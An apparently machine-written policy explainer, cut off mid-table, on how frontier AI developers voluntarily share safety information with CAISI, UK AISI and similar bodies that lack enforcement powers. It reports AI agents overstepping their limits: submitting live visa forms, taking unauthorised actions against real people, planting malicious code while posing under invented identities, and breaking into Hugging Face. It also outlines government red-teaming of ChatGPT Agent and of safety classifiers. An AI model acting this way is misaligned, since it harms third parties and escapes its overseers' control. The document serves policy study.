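# Voluntary safety disclosure by frontier AI developers to oversight bodies without enforcement powers

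## What it means to report to an overseer that cannot compel

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, give outsiders a good deal of safety information that no law requires them to share. They let government testers try models before release, write up the risks they have found, and report when a model does something nobody told it to do. The main public bodies that receive this information in the United States and Britain cannot order a company to cooperate, fine it for refusing, or block its product's release. Much of the national oversight of frontier AI in both countries relies on this voluntary cooperation, and people disagree about whether it can work.

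Disclosure is voluntary when a developer gives a body safety information or model access that no law requires it to give that body. A company may be legally required to send a report to one authority and voluntarily send the same report to another. An overseer without enforcement powers receives safety information but has no legal power to compel its disclosure, fine the developer or block a release.

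The arrangements go back to July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that included outside testing of their models. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. That August the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as its parent agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models" that US agencies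 judge to pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge on audits and internal controls. An order of the same day made "super intelligence" the administration's official term for AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. On 3 December its members met the Accord's signatories and set target dates for auditors and board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

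### Why the overseer depends on the developer

All this matters more because outsiders mostly cannot find out for themselves how dangerous a model is. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts by observing that managing these risks takes up-to-date and reliable information, and that the organisations that build and deploy the systems have significant access to it. A developer has its own test results, versions of the model without safeguards, unannounced models, and logs of its agents' recent activity, while a paying subscriber has only the finished product with its safeguards on.

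In 2026, an Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, and the model submitted the form on the State Department's live website instead. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports a total of 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed. Although the government had received the forms, published accounts indicate that Anthropic told it what they were, in October, about five months after the first submission. It is unknown whether the department would have worked this out on its own.

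This dependence leaves room for selective disclosure, in which a developer reports favourable information and leaves out the rest. An overseer that sees only what the developer shows it will struggle to tell whether anything has been left out. Seeing more doesn't fully solve the problem, because the overseer also needs staff who can understand the material. Haven (2024) pointed out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that leading AI researchers in the private sector could earn close to $1 million, while government agencies offered much more modest pay. The overseer may therefore be short of people who could spot what is missing.

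### The four powers

"Enforcement power" includes the power to demand information, verify it, punish a company, and stop a release. An overseer can have some of these powers without the others. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can subpoena an airline's records but cannot fine the airline or ground its fleet. It therefore helps to identify which of the four powers an overseer lacks.

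An oversight body can compel disclosure if withholding information from it is illegal. Officials can sound as if they have this power when they don't. After Anthropic reported the visa forms, the Super Intelligence Force declared that notifying the government of such incidents, and repairing the harm, was a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. It named no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, which relays a report by Axios. The task force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but their first formal meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 17 October the task force was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's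 *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). This suggests that the "obligation" had no new law behind it, and that a company that ignored it would have risked the administration's anger but not a legal penalty.

Verification means checking a company's account against evidence that the overseer has gathered itself. CAISI does some of this by consent. It runs its own tests, often on models whose safeguards the developers have reduced or removed, so it can check claims about what a model can do. Testing a model won't reveal how many incidents the company had last month or whether it has a bad test result on file. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said on 12 October that the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He raised the idea, then under discussion, of outside auditors who would report to company boards while officials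 kept the ability to check compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The Accord's signatories have since agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but the companies will choose them.

When people say an overseer cannot compel, they usually mean that it cannot punish. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute in 2024, the announcement set out no consequences for a company that disregarded the test results and did not define which findings would call for action. Haven called accountability "the missing link". Kolt and colleagues sketched two reporting schemes, one voluntary and one regulatory. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of their paper by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting only under the regulatory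 scheme. For the voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues proposed instead that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. Losing the deposit would be much like paying a fine, except that the company would have agreed to it beforehand.

In the June order, Trump disclaimed the power to stop a release. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for publishing a new model. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a report that some officials already favoured getting first access to new models without blocking their release. So if government testers find something alarming in an unreleased model, they can warn the developer and other agencies, but the developer still decides when to launch.

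### Who receives the information

The bodies that receive disclosures differ in who runs them and in why they want the information. Government testing institutes want it for measurement. Two of these, CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test models by agreement with their developers. Their characteristic work is pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before its public release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, before and after release, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST described the agreements as a way to bring about voluntary product improvements and to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do.

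The Super Intelligence Force is an advisory task force that reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its four leaders all have other jobs. Clayton runs the intelligence community, Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael is the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, and Kupor directs the government's personnel office. Michael is responsible for building a channel for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that bypass a model's safeguards).

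The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has run an international reporting scheme since February 2025. Companies in many countries answer the same questionnaire about how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

In an industry association, companies share information with each other. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities in their models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The pilot covered Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* claims that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member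 firms. It gives no examples, so the claim is hard to assess.

Private evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or safeguards on terms the developer accepts. One is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. In autumn 2026, METR looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its own agents, according to *AI #192*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI later said it would allow evaluators to work inside the company in "some form", as thezvi put it in *AI #197*.

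### What the developer hands over

An overseer learns the most from model access, because the tester produces the evidence. In a written report, the developer chooses the tests, runs them and describes the results. One example is the system cards OpenAI publishes with its model launches to describe its safety testing. An incident notice is narrower still, since it covers one event that has already happened. Its value depends heavily on how soon it arrives.

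The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting goes one way, from company to authority, after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law or agreement requires it. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and depends on trust. The Forum would treat near misses and odd signals as information sharing, and it warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Its members would do the reporting, so they have an interest in that conclusion, though it may still be right.

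A developer can make any of these disclosures to the overseer alone or to the public. Anthropic did both with the visa forms. It told the State Department on 8 October and the next day published a report that confirmed several incidents without naming the systems affected. Confidential arrangements often include a use limit, a rule on what the receiver may do with a report, such as not passing it to an enforcement agency. For example, the Forum's agreement allows members to use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes.

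There are good reasons for secrecy, since test results can contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the developer was frank or whether the overseer acted on what it learned. In August 2026 the White House kept even the rules from the public. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details of the framework under the June order. A developer outside that group would have to decide whether to opt in to a scheme it had not seen, a difficulty that Semafor raised on the day of the briefing in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

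### Powers next door

An oversight body without enforcement powers can still be part of a government that has other kinds of power over developers. CAISI cannot fine anyone, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers US export controls on advanced chips. Ferguson's FTC enforces consumer protection law. The government is also a large customer that can take its business elsewhere. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

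The Super Intelligence Force also has links to criminal enforcement. In his June order, Trump invited developers to show the government their models (section 3) and told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers (section 4). The Justice Department has since formed its own task force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement on AI and to serve as its main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Kupor has talked of working with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission under existing law. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* reports that legal experts doubt how well that law fits, because legislators did not write product liability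 and anti-hacking statutes with AI models in mind. A report to the Super Intelligence Force will not necessarily reach a prosecutor, but a company's lawyers will probably plan as if it might.

Some enforcers are outside the federal government. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its agents, including a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A promise of leniency from CAISI or Clayton would not have bound California.

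These neighbouring powers give a company reason to be careful about what it puts in writing, but also reason to keep cooperating, particularly if it sees a threat of binding rules if voluntary action fails. That threat is hard to gauge at present, since Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation while his task force considers mandatory reporting. Clayton expressed both sides in a television interview on 17 October, when he said that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat" and asked for a dialogue with companies that is "candid and comprehensive".

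### Where the views part

The first disagreement is over whether a company will be candid with an overseer that can punish it. Some think developers are franker with a body that cannot, because they can report a bad result to it without being penalized. Others answer that developers will leave things out if they have no penalty to fear, and that safety disclosure therefore has to be a legal duty.

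Another question is whether voluntary disclosure will last. Giving access is easy when the tests go well and the launch date is far off, but harder when a finding would delay a product or give a rival the lead. On one view, voluntary disclosure continues at such times only if it is backed by a threat or a reward.

The third question is whether a developer will keep disclosing to a hostile overseer. Here, an overseer is hostile if the developer expects it to use its position or the disclosed information against the developer, whatever the overseer intends. If the overseer cannot compel disclosure, a developer that comes to see it as hostile is free to stop disclosing, but it may have reasons to continue.

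## How the reporting arrangements are designed

The table compares frontier developers' eight main channels for voluntary disclosure as they stood on 3 December 2026. Testing under the CAISI agreements began in 2024, while the Super Intelligence Force's channel for incident reports is still only planned. Several entries are vague because the companies and agencies have published little about the terms.

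| Arrangement | What the developer gives, and when | Who receives it | Limits on use | What becomes public | How the receiver checks | How a company leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | In unpublished agreements | Occasional accounts of the work | Its own tests | No published exit terms |
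| UK AISI access | Models, safeguard prototypes and internal documents, before and after release | UK AISI | In unpublished agreements | Some results, in system cards and UK AISI reports | Its own tests | It can withhold a model |
| June 2026 order | Covered frontier models, up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Several federal agencies | Promised in the order, with details unpublished | Very little; the framework is secret | A classified benchmark | It does not submit a model |
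| The Accord | Monitoring results and audit findings, starting around the end of 2026 | The company's own board committee | None announced | No duty to publish | An auditor whom the company hires | No announced penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force channel | Early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | The task force | None announced | Undecided | Undecided | Not yet in operation |
| OECD framework | Answers to a standard questionnaire | The OECD and the public | None, since anyone can read the answers | The answers | No model testing | It stops answering |
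| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, as they come up | Other member companies | Listed safety and security purposes | The categories, but not the content | No announced procedure | No published exit terms |
| Embedded evaluators | Access from inside the company | An outside evaluator | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Direct observation | It ends the contract |

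The channels also have different members. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord, but neither was among the five companies whose agreements CAISI had announced by May 2026. An official who wanted a picture of the whole industry would have to combine information from several channels.

### Testing by agreement

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that the memoranda OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 give the US institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. NIST announced no similar arrangement for the companies' own test results or incidents.

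By May 2026 the two companies had renegotiated their agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. The current agreements support testing in classified environments, where government experts can presumably use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking. NIST also said that evaluators from across government may take part, and that the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. Other agencies are therefore likely to see something of any model that a developer opens to CAISI.

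In its Action Plan, the administration told regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The CAISI agreements may well forbid regulators from using the test results this way, but outsiders can't check.

Developers often supply models with weaker safeguards so that testers can measure the models' abilities. A fully protected model refuses dangerous requests, so a tester learns how well it refuses but much less about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. If the safeguards are turned off and then restored one at a time, the tester can also measure how much protection each one adds.

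Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both bodies a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them documents on how its safeguards worked and which weaknesses it already knew about, and showed them how its classifiers, separate programs that screen for harmful content, scored each attempt. Testers could therefore tell, as ordinary users could not, which failed attacks had come close to working.

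OpenAI gave UK AISI similar help in testing its protections against biological misuse. The institute received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses as safety monitors. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so it wouldn't lock the testers out. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and safeguard details.

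Such access makes the tests more informative but also more dangerous. In July 2026 UK AISI ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber safeguards turned off. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that these came from 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Because UK AISI, the overseer, was running the tests, it had an incident of its own to disclose. It reported the actions itself and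 is building network controls and live monitoring to catch similar behaviour sooner.

### One weakness from discovery to repair

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the best public account of how CAISI tested it. CAISI's team used early access to understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version.

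The testers found two security flaws. At first they thought neither was useful to an attacker, because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way. They later got past those protections by combining the flaws with a method of misleading the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

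CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI published its account on 12 September. On 25 September, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) briefly confirmed that CAISI had identified security issues. It linked to the companies' own posts for the details.

CAISI found the attack in a product that people were already using, so I would not count this as a success for testing before release, although early access did help the team understand the system. OpenAI gave no exact dates for the discovery or the repair, so readers can't work out how long users were exposed. It also did not say whether CAISI tested the repaired product.

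The case was also easy for a voluntary arrangement to handle, because OpenAI wanted a secure product as much as CAISI did and the repair took a day. A finding that required months of work or a delayed launch would have been a much harder test.

From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI repeatedly tested OpenAI's biological safeguards by attacking prototypes, which OpenAI then strengthened for further testing. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded with product fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies and further training of its classifiers. Repeated testing let the institute check for itself whether the fixes worked. According to OpenAI, by the end, finding an attack that beat the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned a real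 attacker before they found one.

Anthropic reports that, in one case, government testers found a general method of getting harmful exchanges past its classifiers, and the company restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness instead of only patching it. All these accounts come from companies describing their own products, although both institutes have publicly endorsed the collaboration.

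### Early access under the June order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 (Executive Order 14409) sets a threshold based only on cyber capability, whereas CAISI and UK AISI also test for biological and chemical risks. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They then had to design the voluntary framework for early access. The NSA director decides which models count as covered.

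A developer can ask the government whether its model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive the model, and can help choose those partners, as the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Some news reports, including NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026), instead described the 30 days as the period before full public release. Officials had proposed up to 90 days in a draft in May, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

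Since Trump also ruled out any licence or permit requirement, a developer that submits nothing breaks no rule. For developers that do submit a model, the order promises that access will be subject to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Those requirements depend on the framework. Officials finished it by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and presented it to companies the next day without publishing it.

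Some of the framework's contents are known from press reports. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to fall outside it. A mix of administration officials will run the review, with no single agency in charge.

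Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This lets the government test roughly what customers will get. But by then the developer has probably set a launch date and made promises to customers, and 30 days is little time to fix anything serious. In their 2025 work on prototypes, the institutes caught weaknesses earlier, when developers could change course more easily.

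During the review, companies that join are reportedly to keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit their employees' access to it. Nolan took this to mean that a company might have to restrict its own staff's use of the model while the government evaluates it. That would address a risk that other arrangements don't cover, because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer has it. It would also make volunteering a burden for a company whose engineers rely on its newest model.

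The secrecy has drawn criticism from opposing sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations from the left and the right jointly asked the administration in September to release the framework. A voluntary review can become compulsory in practice if customers or agencies make it a condition of doing business, but without the text it is hard to say whether Thierer is right about this one.

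### The Accord's internal audits

The six companies that signed the Accord in September 2026 committed themselves mainly to watching over their own work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers, and the December meeting added dates, which CNA reported:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The companies are to announce a process for implementing controls by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.
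2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems. The companies are to form it by 31 December.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls. The companies are to hire one by 31 December.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the team and the auditor. The companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January to review compliance.

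In this design, the internal team and the auditor report problems to the company's directors. The signatories did not name a government body to receive the audit reports. Officials may still ask for them. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord, according to Stan. Kupor has spoken of letting officials check compliance. Until that happens, the Accord gives the government reason to expect that somebody is checking the controls, but does not provide it with the findings.

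The companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place, so an auditor may start work with no agreed standards to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories also didn't agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both report clean audits after very different examinations.

None of the four layers lets one company inspect another, although Trump said at the signing that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The closest provision is a promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies'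 alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The signatories accepted that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law and said they would carry them out either way, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

### Incident reports to the Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force wants prompt reports of what models have done, while testing and audits deal with what they might do. Emil Michael, who had a part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, is to build the reporting system. When the leaders adopted their charter, they also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to Stan. The task force's recommendations are due in February, at the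 end of its 120 days.

The first difficulty in designing a reporting arrangement is defining an incident. The Anthropic model that submitted visa forms did not compromise the State Department's systems, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The Frontier Model Forum recommends tying formal reports to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and under a strict threshold the visa forms might never have led to a formal report. Yet the task force's leaders treated notification as a duty in this case, and Clayton cited the case when he explained why they were considering mandatory reporting. To satisfy them, a definition will probably have to cover events in which a model acted outside its limits but did no damage.

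The leaders have warned companies against late notification but have not announced a deadline in hours or days. The Forum is concerned that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if the company must also explain the cause. A brief first notice, followed by a fuller report, would largely meet both concerns. The government would still need staff to read the notices and act on them, and the Forum points out that a duty to report does not provide those staff.

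The largest gap is that no one has announced limits on how reports may be used. Because Ferguson is one of the task force's leaders, a company reporting an accident would be reporting partly to the head of the FTC, an enforcement agency. Crowell & Moring count the FTC among the regulators that are investigating alleged AI harms more and more aggressively. In October, Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," MeriTalk reported. A company's lawyers could easily conclude that reporting such an incident amounts to an admission. Clayton has said he wants a candid dialogue, and the task force could make one easier by stating who may see a report and what they may use it for.

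### The OECD, rival companies and resident evaluators

The OECD's reporting framework relies on publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire. It grew out of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 under Japan's presidency and which produced their code of conduct. Every company answers the same questions, on matters such as how it identifies risks and manages security, so readers can compare the answers, much as researchers have scored companies on other voluntary commitments. But because rivals can also read the answers, a company will leave out anything sensitive. The questionnaire also doesn't give the OECD a model to test, so it cannot directly check whether the practices a company describes are working.

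Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, member companies exchange details that would be dangerous to publish, such as a new way of bypassing safeguards, and each can use them to protect its own models. The Forum built legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. It lists nine permitted uses of the information, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and doing safety research. A company that learned of a rival's dangerous capability through the exchange could therefore use the information to design a safety test, but not to build a competing product. The Forum says it is exploring how to share suitable information with governments. For now, no public overseer routinely receives it, and an official who relied on the exchange would depend on companies to keep each other informed.

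Evaluators who work inside a company could see much more than a government tester with access to one model. They might look at internal test results, the logs of the company's agents and models that only its staff use, none of which the tester sees. However, they depend on the company for access and perhaps for future work. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match it. OpenAI later promised to do this in "some form", without specifying what the evaluators may examine, whom they may tell or whether the company can send them away.

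Kolt and colleagues addressed the conflict between secrecy and usefulness by matching the level of detail to the receiver. Under their proposal, a developer would report to government, other developers and independent experts. Officials with secure facilities could receive a full account of a dangerous capability, while rivals would receive enough to check their own models but no commercial secrets. The present arrangements also vary the detail by receiver, but only because each developed separately, so nobody is responsible for checking that the versions agree. A developer could give CAISI a worrying model, the OECD a reassuring description and the Forum nothing, and no single receiver would be able to notice the discrepancy.

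### Unpublished terms

Outsiders can read the June order and the Accord, which Trump posted on Truth Social. The texts of the CAISI agreements and the terms of UK AISI's access to models are not public. The August framework, the benchmark behind it and the list of trusted partners are secret. The Forum has published the categories and permitted uses in its agreement but apparently not the full text.

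As a result, outsiders know more about what developers hand over than about what receivers may do with it. They can't tell whether CAISI may pass a finding to the FTC, or whether a developer can veto publication of a bad result. Some results do become public, such as the UK AISI findings included in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This is better than publishing nothing, but unless the institute also publishes its findings, readers depend on the developer to select which ones to include.

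### How a company leaves

A company can leave most of these arrangements without announcing it, by not handing over its next model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI for testing, although it had given similar US organisations access. This was the first time the institute had missed Anthropic's pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. The British government responded that UK AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Neither side said that the relationship was over, or whether the institute would get the model later.

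UK AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around the same time, and Anthropic had given the institute a preview of Mythos in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reasonably concludes that withholding one model may have been a single decision rather than a policy. The two are hard to tell apart when an arrangement has no exit terms. If Anthropic had been required to give notice and a reason, the institute would at least have known whether to expect the next model.

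Governments can also end these arrangements. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and by May 2026 lawmakers had drafted bills to give it that standing but had not passed any, according to Tom's Hardware. A later administration could close it or change its purpose, and developers would then have to decide whether to offer its successor the same access.

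## The view that developers are franker with a body that cannot punish

Some of the officials and companies behind these arrangements see the lack of enforcement powers as an advantage, because they expect it to make developers franker.

### Who holds the view

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the US institute "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" when he renamed it CAISI, according to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He has since made it industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. Its director, Chris Fall, said when NIST announced the May 2026 agreements that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI". Fall resigned three months into the job, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, but others in the administration have described CAISI's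 role similarly. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants it to concentrate on standards, which he called "what NIST is really good at", MeriTalk reported.

Some lawmakers would make the lack of powers permanent. H.R. 9363, a bill that has passed the House Science Committee, would give a centre at NIST a legal basis for evaluating AI security risks and strengthen its voluntary work with industry. It would also prohibit the centre from regulating, making rules or enforcing them, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The White House had earlier told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

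Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed Trump's June order, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, a trade body, praised the order's "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

Most of these people defended voluntary testing on the grounds that it would not slow innovation, not that it would make companies candid. Companies might welcome a voluntary scheme because it lets them leave things out. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to the argument about frankness, warning that the value of shared information "erodes quickly if participants fear" a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Among scholars, Kolt and colleagues gave the idea only partial support, since even their voluntary scheme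 includes a deposit that a company could lose.

### The argument

The argument starts from the developer knowing the most about its own models. The power to demand documents only partly makes up for this, because an official has to know roughly what to ask for. When engineers have noticed something odd that nobody outside the company has heard of, the overseer will probably learn about it only if the engineers choose to mention it.

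If an enforcer can obtain a report and use it as evidence, the company's lawyers will want to edit it first. They will describe the event narrowly, remove guesses about its cause, and scrutinize any sentence suggesting that staff knew of the problem earlier. Early guesses are often wrong, but other teams need them to look for the same fault. The Forum gives the example of a developer briefing an agency on preliminary findings from its own red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find weaknesses). Few lawyers would want those findings in a file that might reach a court.

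On this view, technical staff speak more freely to other technical staff. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Someone with that background can follow a half-finished explanation and suggest what to try next. The weekly meetings between OpenAI and UK AISI in 2025 are a good example of such a relationship. These relationships depend on particular people, though. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director.

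Finally, agencies and companies can change voluntary terms faster than Congress can change a law. NIST says it drafted the CAISI agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. By contrast, a draft bill to authorise $100 million for CAISI had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress even before it was introduced, because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws. But officials can also use this flexibility to restrict CAISI. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models.

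The argument depends most on the claim that a company's lawyers edit a report less heavily when the body receiving it cannot punish the company. If a court or another agency could obtain a report made to CAISI, the lawyers would edit it just as heavily, and taking powers away from CAISI would do very little to make reports franker.

### When a company reports

The argument can be put as a condition. A company reports when the help and credit it expects are worth more than the chance that someone uses the report against it, multiplied by the loss if they do:

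B > p × L

Here B is the value of the help and credit, p is the chance of adverse use, and L is the loss. Help might be a second team's work on a security flaw. Credit can be worth money. Lisa Falzone of the security company Athena Security told TechTarget that a federal review could become a "meaningful trust signal" for customers choosing a supplier.

Suppose a developer finds a flaw in a model it has already released. The numbers here are invented. The developer values the help and credit it would get for reporting the flaw at $2 million, and expects to lose $50 million if an enforcer acts on the report. The oversight body passes half of its reports to the enforcer, which acts on a fifth of those. The chance that the enforcer acts on the report is therefore 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, and the expected loss is $5 million. That is more than the $2 million benefit, so the developer keeps quiet.

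Suppose the government separates the receiver from the enforcer and adds a use limit, so that only one report in ten gets through to the enforcer. The chance of a loss falls to 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, and the expected loss falls to $1 million. The developer reports, even though the enforcer is as strict as before. The break-even chance is B divided by L, which is 4% here.

| Invented case | B | p | L | p × L | Does it report? |
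|---|---|---|---|---|---|
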